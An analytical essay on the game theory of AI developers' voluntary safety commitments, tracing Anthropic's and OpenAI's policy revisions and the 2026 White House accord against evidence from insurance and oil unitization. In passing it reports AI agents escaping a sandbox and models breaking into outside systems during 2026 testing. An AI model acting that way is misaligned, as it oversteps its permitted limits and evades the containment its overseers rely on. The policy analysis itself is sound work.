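If developers have to agree to safety commitments before results arrive, companies should have found it easy to promise precautions in 2023, when the capability thresholds were still distant, and weakened those promises as their models approached them. Something like this did happen. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, and in February 2026 it withdrew the promise.

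This is only a rough test, because one company's safety framework is not a contract with its rivals, and the company can change it without their consent. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, the board approves them, and the company publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. The record shows how long one-sided promises last, but we can only infer how a mutual promise would have fared.

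### Why promises are cheaper early on

In his September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky argued for promising early on the grounds that people who disagree about how near a danger is can still agree on what to do if it comes. This argument would apply even to a company with no rivals, because it has nothing to do with insurance.

Such a promise gets harder to make as a company becomes more likely to reach the threshold. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause would cost the company 10 and that promising one earns it goodwill worth 1 from its staff, customers and regulators. If the company sees a 2 per cent chance of reaching the threshold, it expects the promise to cost 0.2, so it makes the promise. It would do so at any chance up to 10 per cent. Once a test shows that its model has reached the threshold, the promise would cost the full 10, and the company refuses.

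A company that has already made a promise, but can amend its own framework, faces a similar choice. Suppose that going back on its word would do the company 3 units of harm. If keeping the promise would do 2 units of harm, the company will keep it even after a test shows that it has to act on it. If keeping the promise would do 10 units of harm, the company will drop it as soon as it sees more than a 30 per cent chance of having to act on it. Companies are therefore likely to keep their less burdensome promises after bad results, but to drop the more burdensome ones before the results arrive.

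Karnofsky wanted the promises to be specific. In his example, the threshold was a model that would give a malicious person a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggested defining "substantial" as more than 10 per cent for someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend. But he described the effort as "experimenting and prototyping", and warned that many of the tests and precautions might look ill-conceived within a year or two. He didn't expect voluntary promises to stop companies racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped the promises would show regulators what was practical, perhaps in time for binding rules about two years later.

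### The record from 2023 to early 2026

Most of the dates below come from the changelog in Anthropic's policy. The May 2024 entry describes the commitments, quoted by Karnofsky, that companies made at a summit in Seoul. The April 2025 entry comes from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

| Date | Promise or change | Evidence at the time, or reason given |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic promises to pause training if its safeguards fall behind | Models are mostly chat interfaces, and Anthropic leaves its higher safety levels largely undefined |
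| May 2024 | Sixteen companies promise to set thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model if they can't keep its risks below them | Most of the companies have yet to choose their thresholds |
| October 2024 | Anthropic stops treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, and adds a threshold for AI research | It no longer thinks that the original level of autonomy calls for stronger safeguards |
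| March 2025 | Anthropic drops a promise to define its tests one safety level ahead | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels |
| April 2025 | OpenAI reserves the right to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Such a release would raise the danger whatever OpenAI did |
| May 2025 | Anthropic narrows its security standard and activates its stronger safeguards | It judges that the insiders it now excludes add little to the risk |
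| February 2026 | Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause regardless of what rivals do | Ambiguous thresholds, politics hostile to regulation, and precautions too hard to achieve alone |

The Seoul commitments are the closest the industry has come to a joint if-then promise. Each company was to set its own thresholds, with advice from trusted bodies such as its home government. Nobody had to compensate anyone, and no company's duty depended on what another did, so if one signatory had paused, the others could have carried on as before.

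In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. That promise would have fixed the tests well before anyone had results from them. The company instead promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same revision added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources to develop weapons.

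In May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security standard need not stop sophisticated employees, or employees working for a foreign state, from stealing a model. Previously, the standard had explicitly excluded only the most sophisticated employees working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen if someone found a general way around the model's restrictions than if an employee stole it. The reasoning is plausible, but a company that wanted to make a promise easier to keep just before it took effect might have made the same change.

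### Anthropic's reasons for withdrawing its promise

The original commitment, as PC Gamer quotes it, required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Anthropic blamed much of its decision to drop this commitment on ambiguous evidence. Its models had come close to some thresholds, but the company often could not tell whether they had crossed them.

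Biology was the clearest example. Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing did not show that the risk was high either, because the quick tests are easier than the real task. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, which also gave ambiguous results. By the time such trials finish, more powerful models are available.

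Anthropic's own doubts weakened the case for action it had hoped to make to other companies and governments. Meanwhile, the American government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the highest safety levels alone. It cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

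In the policy itself, Anthropic gives more weight to what its rivals do. It argues that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost cites a statement in which the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

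Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth anything. Before its models reached the higher levels, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, describing the situation it feared as one that had "not yet arisen". It did not refuse to pause after a test result required it. The simple calculation above would lead a company to abandon a burdensome promise at this same early stage.

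The new policy also added a requirement that Anthropic publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, with outside review in certain circumstances. Anthropic sets public safety goals and grades its own progress, although it doesn't treat the goals as binding.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause with promises that depend on its competitors. Two of these promises can require a delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

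- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It can stop waiting if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

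Anthropic promises restraint when its lead is clear, although the insurance argument suggests that a developer will resist restraint once it knows it is ahead. The race models explain the promise better, because in them a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe and still win, so it gives up little by promising restraint. Neither promise covers a close race in which even one competitor is careless. Close races are the most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

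OpenAI's April 2025 clause also depends on what rivals do, but it lets the company loosen its obligations, whereas Anthropic's promises can become stricter. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that lowering the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

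Clauses of this kind are common. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from established risk management, including practice in aviation and nuclear power. They found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could allow standards to weaken together. For example, three companies might each have safeguards rated 10 and promise only to do no worse than the least careful of the others. If one drops to 6, the other two can also drop to 6 without breaking their promises.

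The scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for Cohere, with a median of 18. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. No company reached 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, and most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for big decisions like pausing development. Stelling and colleagues compared a very young field with industries that have decades of practice, so low scores are not surprising. They also scored what companies had written down, which may differ from what the companies do. Still, about two months later, Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause.

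Promises that depend on rivals can also raise standards. If every leading developer promised to be careful as long as the others were, they could all stay careful without signing an agreement. But each would need convincing evidence about every competitor, and a single careless developer would release all of them from the promise.

### Why did the promises weaken?

Ambiguous thresholds explain why Anthropic struggled to persuade anyone else, but not why it gave up its own promise. A company that is unsure whether its model has crossed a threshold can act as if it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it applied its stronger safeguards as a precaution, and OpenAI did the same with Astra in August 2026.

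Competition is a better explanation, and several of the people involved gave it. According to Semafor, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. But this differs from the insurance argument, in which the neighbours' deal fails because the lucky owner knows they have nothing to gain. Anthropic said it feared falling behind if it paused alone. A developer with that fear should want a mutual agreement, and may want one just as much after the results as before.

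Politics also mattered, because Anthropic's plan depended on governments acting as models approached the thresholds. This plan to reach agreement after the results largely failed, which gives some support to the claim about timing. But the results were too unclear to show what effect strong evidence would have had. Clearer bad news came later in 2026, when several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems or reached beyond their test environments. Six companies then signed a joint accord at the White House in September, though its terms were modest.

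Some revisions probably reflect better understanding. Anthropic decided in 2024 that one of its thresholds was too low, but it also added thresholds for dangers it had overlooked or described too loosely. If the company had only been looking for excuses, nearly every change would probably have lightened its obligations. Outsiders can't always tell why a company revised its commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened theirs without a clear justification, and noted that it is hard to distinguish learning from backsliding without a record of the changes and the reasons for them.

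The law may also have given companies a reason to promise less. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, and a vague promise is harder to violate than a precise one, although it is still unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic uses a separate compliance document to meet such legal requirements, so the risk of fines probably wasn't the main reason for its February revision.

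Anthropic's record fits an explanation based on cost better than one based on timing alone. The company activated its stronger safeguards in 2025, when its promise came due, and found that it could do so at a reasonable cost. It abandoned the much more expensive promises for higher levels before they came due. If results alone caused companies to drop commitments, Anthropic should have dropped the 2025 promise first. But this is one company's history, and Anthropic gave several reasons at once, so we can't tell from it which mattered most.

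The early promises also achieved some of what Karnofsky hoped for. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version. According to GovAI, such frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company can't repeal those laws, even if it rewrites its own voluntary promises.

### Restraint after the results

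In 2026, developers that knew a great deal about their own models still limited the models' use or development several times. OpenAI restricted its internal use of Astra in August. In September, it also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from a sandbox, an enclosed environment for running software safely. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), OpenAI said this had "a real competitive cost".

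Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in an essay he presented as a second part to his September call for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He said the company wanted better alignment, and better security for the files that make up the model, before training it. No incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

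METR estimates that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, six weeks of progress lengthens them by about 30 per cent. Anthropic may lose less progress than this, because its researchers can keep improving existing models in the meantime.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). Amodei's main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more powerful successors without human involvement.

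These decisions suggest that developers will sometimes restrain themselves even after they know how strong their models are. But the delays were short, and each company chose how long its own would last. OpenAI restricted Astra under its framework, but it paused in September because of an accident, and Anthropic delayed because of a standard it had only recently set. Neither company asked its rivals to do anything in return. We don't know how either would behave if its safeguards needed a year or more of work.

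### The White House Accord

The agreement that six companies reached in September 2026 asks much less of them than a pause. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September. It calls for four layers of oversight, as Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

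1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave during training and deployment.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator that checks them from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

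The companies' promises originally had no deadlines. In December they agreed to form their safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The promises are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

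Rivals signed this agreement even though they already knew a good deal about who was ahead, probably because it places roughly the same requirements on all of them and lets the leader keep its lead. It sets no capability threshold and doesn't specify when anyone must stop, so it is not an if-then commitment. It could make such a commitment easier to reach later, since developers that promised each other to pause would need trusted auditors to check that everyone had done so.

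### Setting a limit when the scores are public

OpenAI has proposed something closer to a joint if-then commitment. In November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one.

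They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of 2, meaning the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum that no developer could go below without proving its safeguards were good enough.

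Altman and Brockman argue that careful developers need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. Anthropic had a similar reason for giving up its unconditional promise. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that ignored it. Antitrust law may also restrict what competitors can agree to.

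If the insurance argument is right, OpenAI acted in an awkward order by publishing its loss figures about a week before Altman and Brockman made their proposal. Anthropic published its figures a few days afterwards. Both companies now have a better idea of which of them a given limit would stop first, so each has a reason to argue for the limit that suits it. They would have found it easier to choose a limit impartially before either had seen the other's figures.

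The damage may not be great. The companies' figures are hard to compare, and the lead could change before anyone reaches the limit. OpenAI also suggests that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Such a limit would depend on danger as well as on which company is ahead, and a leader about to lose control of its model would have good reason to accept it.

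Jared Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also thought that a limit based on it would lead developers to use more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more capable while hardly changing its pretraining loss. This technical objection is serious, but Kaplan raised it after both companies had published their figures, so OpenAI may wonder whether Anthropic also objects because the measure would put it at a disadvantage.

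## What happened in insurance markets when information came before the contract?

Leading AI developers have signed too few agreements with one another for anyone to compare early ones with late ones. Insurance has a much longer record, and economists have measured what happens when information arrives before people sign. When health insurers reset their prices every year, they and their customers often have the same information, as in the Hirshleifer effect. With genetic tests, usually only the buyer knows the result, which leads to adverse selection. Most of the evidence concerns private information, although the case for agreeing before evaluations rests mainly on shared information.

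### Genetic tests that only the buyer has seen

Huntington's disease gradually takes away people's control over their movements and their ability to think clearly. Symptoms usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and patients die about 20 years later. Most end up in a nursing home, and there is no cure. The child of someone with the disease has a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it, and since 1993 a test has been able to show who has the mutation.

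Oster, Shoulson and colleagues (2009) examined in *Genetic Adverse Selection* whether people who learn their result buy long-term care insurance. They used a study of about 1,000 Americans and Canadians who had a close relative with the disease but had not taken the test when they joined. Interviewers contacted them roughly every nine months. During the study, 91 participants took the test privately, and the researchers could infer the result for 67 from later symptoms or from what people said about their own risk.

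American insurers asked applicants whether they had been diagnosed with Huntington's disease, but not about their genetic risk or their parents' health. A healthy carrier of the mutation could therefore buy a policy at the ordinary price without lying. The typical buyer could expect to get back 82 cents for each dollar paid in. A 40-year-old with a 50 per cent chance of carrying the mutation could expect $2.40, and a known carrier almost $4.

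| Group | Risk of Huntington's | Share with long-term care insurance |
|---|---|---|
| General population, 65 and under | Almost none | 9.9% |
| At risk, not tested | About 50% | 24.8% |
| Tested, no mutation | None | 18.8% |
| Tested, carries the mutation | Near certain | 49.2% |

The general population in this comparison was older on average, but adjusting for age lowers its figure only slightly, to 8.2 per cent. The fairest comparison is between tested people with and without the mutation, since chance alone decides which of them inherited it. These groups are small, and once Oster and colleagues allow for other differences and for repeated interviews with the same people, the gap between them is of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the method). The timing also suggests that the test caused the gap, because carriers' ownership rose sharply after they learned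 their result and showed no clear rise before. In an earlier trial of testing for Alzheimer's disease, people who learned that they had a risky gene were nearly six times as likely to change their long-term care insurance within a year as people who received no result.

This buying did little harm to insurers, because only about one person in 10,000 carries the Huntington's mutation. Oster and colleagues modelled how common such knowledge would have to become before it changed the market. As long as few buyers know that they will need care, an insurer can charge everyone the same price and cover its losses on the informed buyers with its profits on the rest. When informed people make up more than about 2.5 per cent of the population, the insurer does better to raise the price sharply and sell only to them. Under a different assumption about demand, the threshold is 5 per cent. The researchers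 estimated that tests available at the time could have let about 0.1 per cent of the population know that they would need care.

### Hiding a result from the insurer

A law that stops insurers from seeing test results protects people who get bad results, but other people have to pay for that protection. Suppose 10 people out of 100 will need care costing $100,000 each, and insurers have no other costs. While nobody knows who the 10 are, a fair premium is $10,000. Then a perfect test becomes available. People who test negative stop buying insurance. Those who test positive keep buying it, and the insurer can't tell them from people who haven't taken the test.

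| People who take the test | People still buying | Premium that covers the claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10,000 |
| 10 | 91 | $10,989 |
| 50 | 55 | $18,182 |
| 100 | 10 | $100,000 |

When only 10 people take the test, keeping the results secret from insurers costs everyone else less than $1,000 each and saves the one who gets a bad result from financial ruin. When everyone takes it, only people certain to claim still want a policy. Their premium equals the full cost of their care, which is what they would pay if insurers could see every result, so secrecy no longer helps them. In practice the market would probably collapse sooner than in the table, since many untested people would refuse to pay $18,182 for a policy worth $10,000 to the average person.

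Secrecy is therefore no substitute for buying a binding policy before the test exists, because it withholds the news from only one side.

Oster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for the long-term care market. Below the tipping point, customers as a group gain from keeping test results private, though people without the mutation pay somewhat more. Above it, letting insurers see the results would leave people with the mutation no worse off and allow everyone else to buy insurance again.

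Lawmakers have mostly favoured keeping genetic results from insurers. A 2008 American federal law stops health insurers from using them but does not cover life, disability or long-term care insurance, although some states go further. Britain relies on a code agreed between the government and the industry. Under the 2018 version, insurers can ask only about test results for Huntington's disease, and only for life insurance above £500,000. A 2017 Canadian law prevents companies from demanding a genetic test or its results as a condition of a contract. Australia's government announced in 2024 that it would ban life insurers from using genetic results, after the industry had limited its own use of them for several years.

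Predictions of harm from these rules have been modest so far. *Future implications of polygenic risk scores for life insurance underwriting* reports that two statistical experts modelled a ban for Canada's privacy commissioner while the country was considering its law, and both expected a negligible effect in the medium term. The same article predicts little disruption from newer tests that combine many genes into one score. These tests are much less predictive than the Huntington's test, and most people will have a high score for some diseases and a low one for others. *Genomics and Insurance in the United Kingdom* notes that giving insurers more information would reduce adverse selection but might conflict with other things people want from insurance.

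Disclosure causes another problem, which *Personalized health predictions challenge existing insurance frameworks* (2026) describes. If insurers can use test results, some people will avoid a test that might help them, while others will feel pressure to take one in the hope of a lower premium. Only 5 to 10 per cent of people at risk of Huntington's have taken the test, though the lack of a cure and the fear of living with a bad result are also important reasons for the low uptake.

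### Health insurance when both sides know

A person who buys health insurance one year at a time faces reclassification risk, the risk that new information about their health will raise the price of their future insurance. The Hirshleifer effect recurs with each annual contract, because a customer who learns of an illness before signing has lost the chance to insure against it. This happens even when the insurer also knows about the illness, so that there is no adverse selection.

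Governments can prevent it by making insurers charge healthy and sick people the same, a rule known as community rating. But people still know how healthy they are, so the sick choose generous policies and drive up the cost of those policies. Handel, Hendel and Whinston's *Equilibria in Health Exchanges* (2015) estimates which problem does more damage. It uses three years of medical claims and insurance choices from employees of a large company to simulate a market with two policies, one covering about 90 per cent of medical costs and the other about 60 per cent.

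Under community rating, healthy people avoided the better policy, which raised its price until nobody bought it. Everyone ended up with the 60 per cent policy at $4,051 a year. A typical employee would have paid $619 a year to have everyone on the better policy instead, priced at its average cost.

Handel and colleagues then let insurers divide people into four equal groups by predicted medical costs. About a third of the healthiest group now bought the better policy, for $1,550. But the price of the basic policy ranged from $289 in the healthiest group to $9,802 in the sickest, and anyone could move between groups as they aged. Someone who didn't yet know how their health would develop would have given up $3,082 every year from age 25 to 65 to have community rating instead. That is five times the cost of adverse selection and about half of average medical spending.

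The more precisely insurers could price people's health, the worse the loss became:

| Health groups that insurers could price separately | Yearly loss compared with community rating |
|---|---|
| 2 | $1,920 |
| 4 | $3,082 |
| 10 | $5,357 |
| 50 | $11,578 |

These figures assume a steady income and no saving or borrowing. If people can save and borrow freely, the yearly loss from pricing four groups falls to $1,540, but the cost of adverse selection also falls, to $269. Managers at the company were an exception because their pay rose steeply with age. If they couldn't borrow, they preferred health-based prices, which kept their premiums low while they were young and less well paid. That preference disappeared if insurers could also charge by age. The largest loss estimates are less reliable, because standard measures of caution can give implausible answers when people stand to lose very large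 sums.

This is probably the best estimate of the loss that shared news can cause, although it comes from a simulation of one company's workforce. The simulation also assumes that everyone must buy one of the two policies, so adverse selection could push people into a worse policy but couldn't drive them out of the market, as it might if they could refuse both.

### Why insurers turn some people away at any price

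Between 2007 and 2009, the four largest American health insurers rejected about one in seven people who applied for individual policies. Many older people with certain medical conditions can't buy long-term care insurance either. Most of them will not need a nursing home in the next five years, so there is still a risk to insure, and insurers could presumably charge them a higher price.

*Private Information and Insurance Rejections* (Hendren, 2013) argues that no price would work, because any price the insurer sets will attract mainly people who expect to need more care than it covers. For example, an insurer can see that an applicant has had a stroke, but the applicant also knows whether their children will look after them and how hard they are willing to work at physical therapy.

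Hendren derives a condition for when this prevents all trade. Suppose a person has a chance p of a loss, and an extra unit of wealth is worth R times as much to them after the loss as without it. For each unit paid out after a loss, they would give up at most

R × p ÷ (1 − p)

units if no loss occurs. Everyone with a higher risk would also want the policy, so the insurer has to charge enough to cover the average risk, E, of everyone at p or above. It needs at least E ÷ (1 − E). If no applicant is willing to pay that much, the insurer can't profitably offer any policy, or any menu of policies.

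The two neighbours' preferences show how easily this can happen. Suppose many householders each have 100 units of wealth, which a fire would reduce to 25. With square-root preferences, an extra unit is worth twice as much to them after a fire as without one, so R is 2. Each householder privately knows their own chance of a fire, and these chances are spread evenly from zero to 100 per cent.

| Householder's chance of fire | Most the householder would give up | Average chance among those at least as risky | Least the insurer needs |
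|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 75% | 3 |
| 80% | 8 | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 18 | 95% | 19 |

The best offer is always one unit too low, so nobody can buy insurance, even though every householder would like some at a price that reflected their own risk.

To test the idea, Hendren used an American survey that asks older people to estimate their chances of events such as entering a nursing home. He compared their answers with what later happened to them, and used insurers' guidelines to work out who would have been rejected. Among people insurers would have rejected, the answers helped predict losses even after he accounted for what insurers could observe. He found no clear sign of such private knowledge among people insurers would have accepted.

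He then estimated that a market could exist only if the rejected group were willing to pay at least 82 per cent above a fair price for long-term care insurance, 66 per cent for disability insurance and 42 per cent for life insurance. Earlier research suggested that most 65-year-olds would pay no more than 60 per cent extra for long-term care insurance, so the 82 per cent estimate is high enough to explain the rejections in that market. The evidence for life insurance is weaker, because the difference between the accepted and rejected groups was not statistically significant.

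Hendren's results also help explain why earlier studies found little adverse selection in some of these markets. Those studies compared people who bought insurance with people who didn't, but insurers had already turned away the applicants most likely to cause adverse selection.

### Waiting periods, deadlines and named storms

Even a public flood forecast can cause adverse selection if insurance prices don't respond to it. The American government's flood insurance programme does not raise its prices as a river rises. Suppose a house has a 1 per cent chance each year of a flood that would do $100,000 of damage, so a fair policy costs $1,000. If forecasters then announce a 50 per cent chance of a flood this week, the owner can buy a policy with an expected payout of $50,000 for $1,000.

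The programme therefore makes most new customers wait 30 days before their insurance starts, by which time the flood in the forecast will usually have passed. Congress extended the wait from five days to 30 in 1994, after severe floods in the Midwest the year before. People who need flood insurance to complete a mortgage don't have to wait, since they are buying because of the loan and not the forecast.

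Farmers who want government-backed crop insurance have to buy it by a fixed date, usually before planting for spring crops. In 1994 Congress moved these dates 30 days earlier. The deadline stops farmers from waiting to see how the season develops, although forecasts based on El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, can still reach them months ahead. Private insurers often stop selling new windstorm policies once forecasters have named an approaching storm. They could in theory charge much more instead, but they can't easily change prices within a few days, and a single storm could bring claims from almost all their new customers at once.

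These rules show that insurers and lawmakers take the problem seriously, but not how much money would be lost without them. There is better evidence that high-risk people concentrate in schemes whose premiums don't reflect their risk. *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance* reviews research from several countries and finds this pattern, for example, in the public schemes of Australia, Chile and Germany.

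An AI agreement that offers every developer equal terms would have the same weakness if developers could still sign it after the results came out.

### Oil companies above the same reservoir

In some ways, AI developers are more like oil companies drilling into the same underground reservoir than like insurance customers. Oil flows beneath property boundaries, and under American law it belongs to whoever brings it to the surface, so each company drills quickly to get the oil before its neighbours do. This wastes money on unnecessary wells and lowers the underground pressure, which leaves some of the oil permanently trapped. In 1980 the United States had 88 per cent of the world's active oil wells but only 14 per cent of its production.

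Companies can avoid the waste through unitization, in which one company runs the whole field and all of them share the proceeds. In some kinds of field, an early agreement could increase oil recovery by two to five times. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, found that companies could agree fairly easily before they drilled. At that stage all the leases looked much the same, and nobody knew whether a simple formula, such as sharing by area, would help or hurt them.

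Drilling gave each company private information about its own part of the field. Even when the companies saw the same data, their engineers interpreted it differently. On one Texas field, estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100 per cent, which helped delay an agreement for nine years. The companies had only one chance to get their shares right, because after unitization nobody could tell which lease the oil would otherwise have come from.

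Libecap and Wiggins compared early and late bargaining in three states with different rules. In Wyoming, where most of the oil was on federal land, the government encouraged companies to unite before they had found oil. Oklahoma and Texas allowed agreements only after companies had developed a field. In Oklahoma, companies holding 63 per cent of the land could force the rest to join, whereas Texas required everyone to consent. The table shows the share of each state's oil that came from fully united fields.

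| Year | Wyoming | Oklahoma | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 58% | 9% | 0% |
| 1960 | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| 1975 | 82% | 38% | 20% |

After Libecap and Wiggins adjusted for field size and remaining oil, Wyoming's share averaged about 58 percentage points higher than Texas's. The two states differed in more than timing. To reward companies that united, the federal government also extended their leases and exempted them from a limit on how much land they could hold, and it didn't require unanimity.

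A comparison within Wyoming gives stronger evidence about timing. On older federal fields that companies had already developed, negotiations were slow and often failed, much as they did in Texas, even though the exemption from the land limit still applied. Companies discovered the state's largest field in 1917 but did not unite it until 1939.

The Oklahoma figures show that compelling companies to join an agreement can partly make up for bad timing. In about half of a sample of 261 fields there, at least one company had not approved the agreement, so the Texas rule would have blocked it.

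*Oil field unitization* (Wiggins and Libecap, 1985) also concluded that private information about the value of leases was the main reason negotiations failed. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization* (Wiggins, Hackett and Battalio, 1991) found in a laboratory experiment that imperfect information undermined these contracts. This problem is closer to adverse selection than to the Hirshleifer effect. Agreement became easier when companies had nearly emptied a field and could all see what each lease was worth, though by then much of the benefit of cooperating had gone. If knowing who was lucky had been the main obstacle, those late negotiations should have been the hardest.

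### From insurance customers to AI developers

An insurer with thousands of customers can absorb the losses from a few who have private information about their own risk. The market that Oster and colleagues studied could cope until informed buyers made up a few per cent of the population. If two AI developers insure each other and one of them has a private test result, half the market is informed from the start, with no large group of uninformed customers to share the cost. The damage from private results could therefore be much greater than in the genetic evidence.

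Unlike ordinary customers, large developers can also negotiate individual terms, pay for inspections and let outside evaluators examine their models. In the market that Handel and colleagues studied, nobody could bargain over a personal contract. However, oil companies spent years arguing about what their data meant, even though they were large, expert and free to exchange it. Developers that disagree about whether a benchmark measures real ability could easily do the same.

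The oil evidence also weakens the earlier argument that two AI developers in a dangerous race could still agree to hold back after learning who was ahead, because the laggard could pay the leader to join. Cooperation in oil fields also increased the total for everyone to share, but such payments rarely produced an agreement because every company had a reason to claim that its lease was better than it looked. A payment can secure a late AI agreement only if the developers roughly agree on who is ahead and by how much.

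Health insurance customers don't compete with one another, so when one learns that they are ill, nobody else becomes healthier or takes more risks as a result. Good news for one AI developer is usually bad news for its rivals, and may lead them to cut back on safety. Handel and colleagues' figures leave out any such reaction, so their finding that shared news costs five times as much as adverse selection can't be applied to AI.

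Compulsion would also work differently for AI developers. Governments can require everyone to buy health insurance, and Oklahoma could force a minority of oil companies into an agreement. With only three or four leading developers, a rule like Oklahoma's might let the laggards outvote the leader, who would probably oppose the rule. Libecap and Wiggins found that the oil companies that resisted private agreements also fought regulations that would have made agreement easier, and that this was why Texas had such weak rules.

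People's reluctance to take genetic tests suggests that developers may also choose easier tests or put off testing if the results determine what they have to pay or give up. That could leave everyone unaware of a dangerous capability, whereas avoiding a genetic test harms mainly the person and their family. Agreeing on the terms first would remove part of the incentive to avoid rigorous testing, as long as the payments didn't depend on results that developers could influence.

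Developers could adapt some of the rules that insurers use. With a waiting period, an agreement would cover only models whose training started after everyone had signed, so no developer could join just because its current model had disappointed. The federal oil agreements set shares by land area, which everyone could measure before drilling, and let a lease start earning only once a well had shown oil beneath it. Developers could likewise agree on a formula based on something they can already measure, such as computing power, and decide in advance which test results would bring it into effect. They would need to choose carefully, because if they later paused together, nobody would find out who would have won.

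## What keeps a developer that turns out to be ahead from leaving?

An insurance agreement that two developers sign before their tests is of little use to the one that falls behind if the other can leave. Economists call this problem limited commitment, meaning that any party can leave an agreement whenever it would gain by leaving.

Self-interest can sometimes keep people to a deal that no court enforces. Suppose the two neighbours face their gamble every year, and chance decides afresh each time which of them gets 100 units and which gets 25. If they always share equally, each has 62.5 units a year, worth 7.91 on the square-root scale. A lucky neighbour who leaves keeps all 100 units this year, worth 10, but then bears the risk alone in every later year, which is worth 7.5 on average. Leaving therefore gains 2.09 now and loses an average of 0.41 in each later year. The lucky neighbour will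 stay only if each year matters at least 84 per cent as much as the year before.

The calculation depends on different neighbours being lucky in different years. A neighbour who was lucky every year would have no use for future insurance and would leave at once. A developer whose AI speeds up its own research may be closer to that position, because its lead could help it stay ahead.

### News can damage an agreement that both sides have signed

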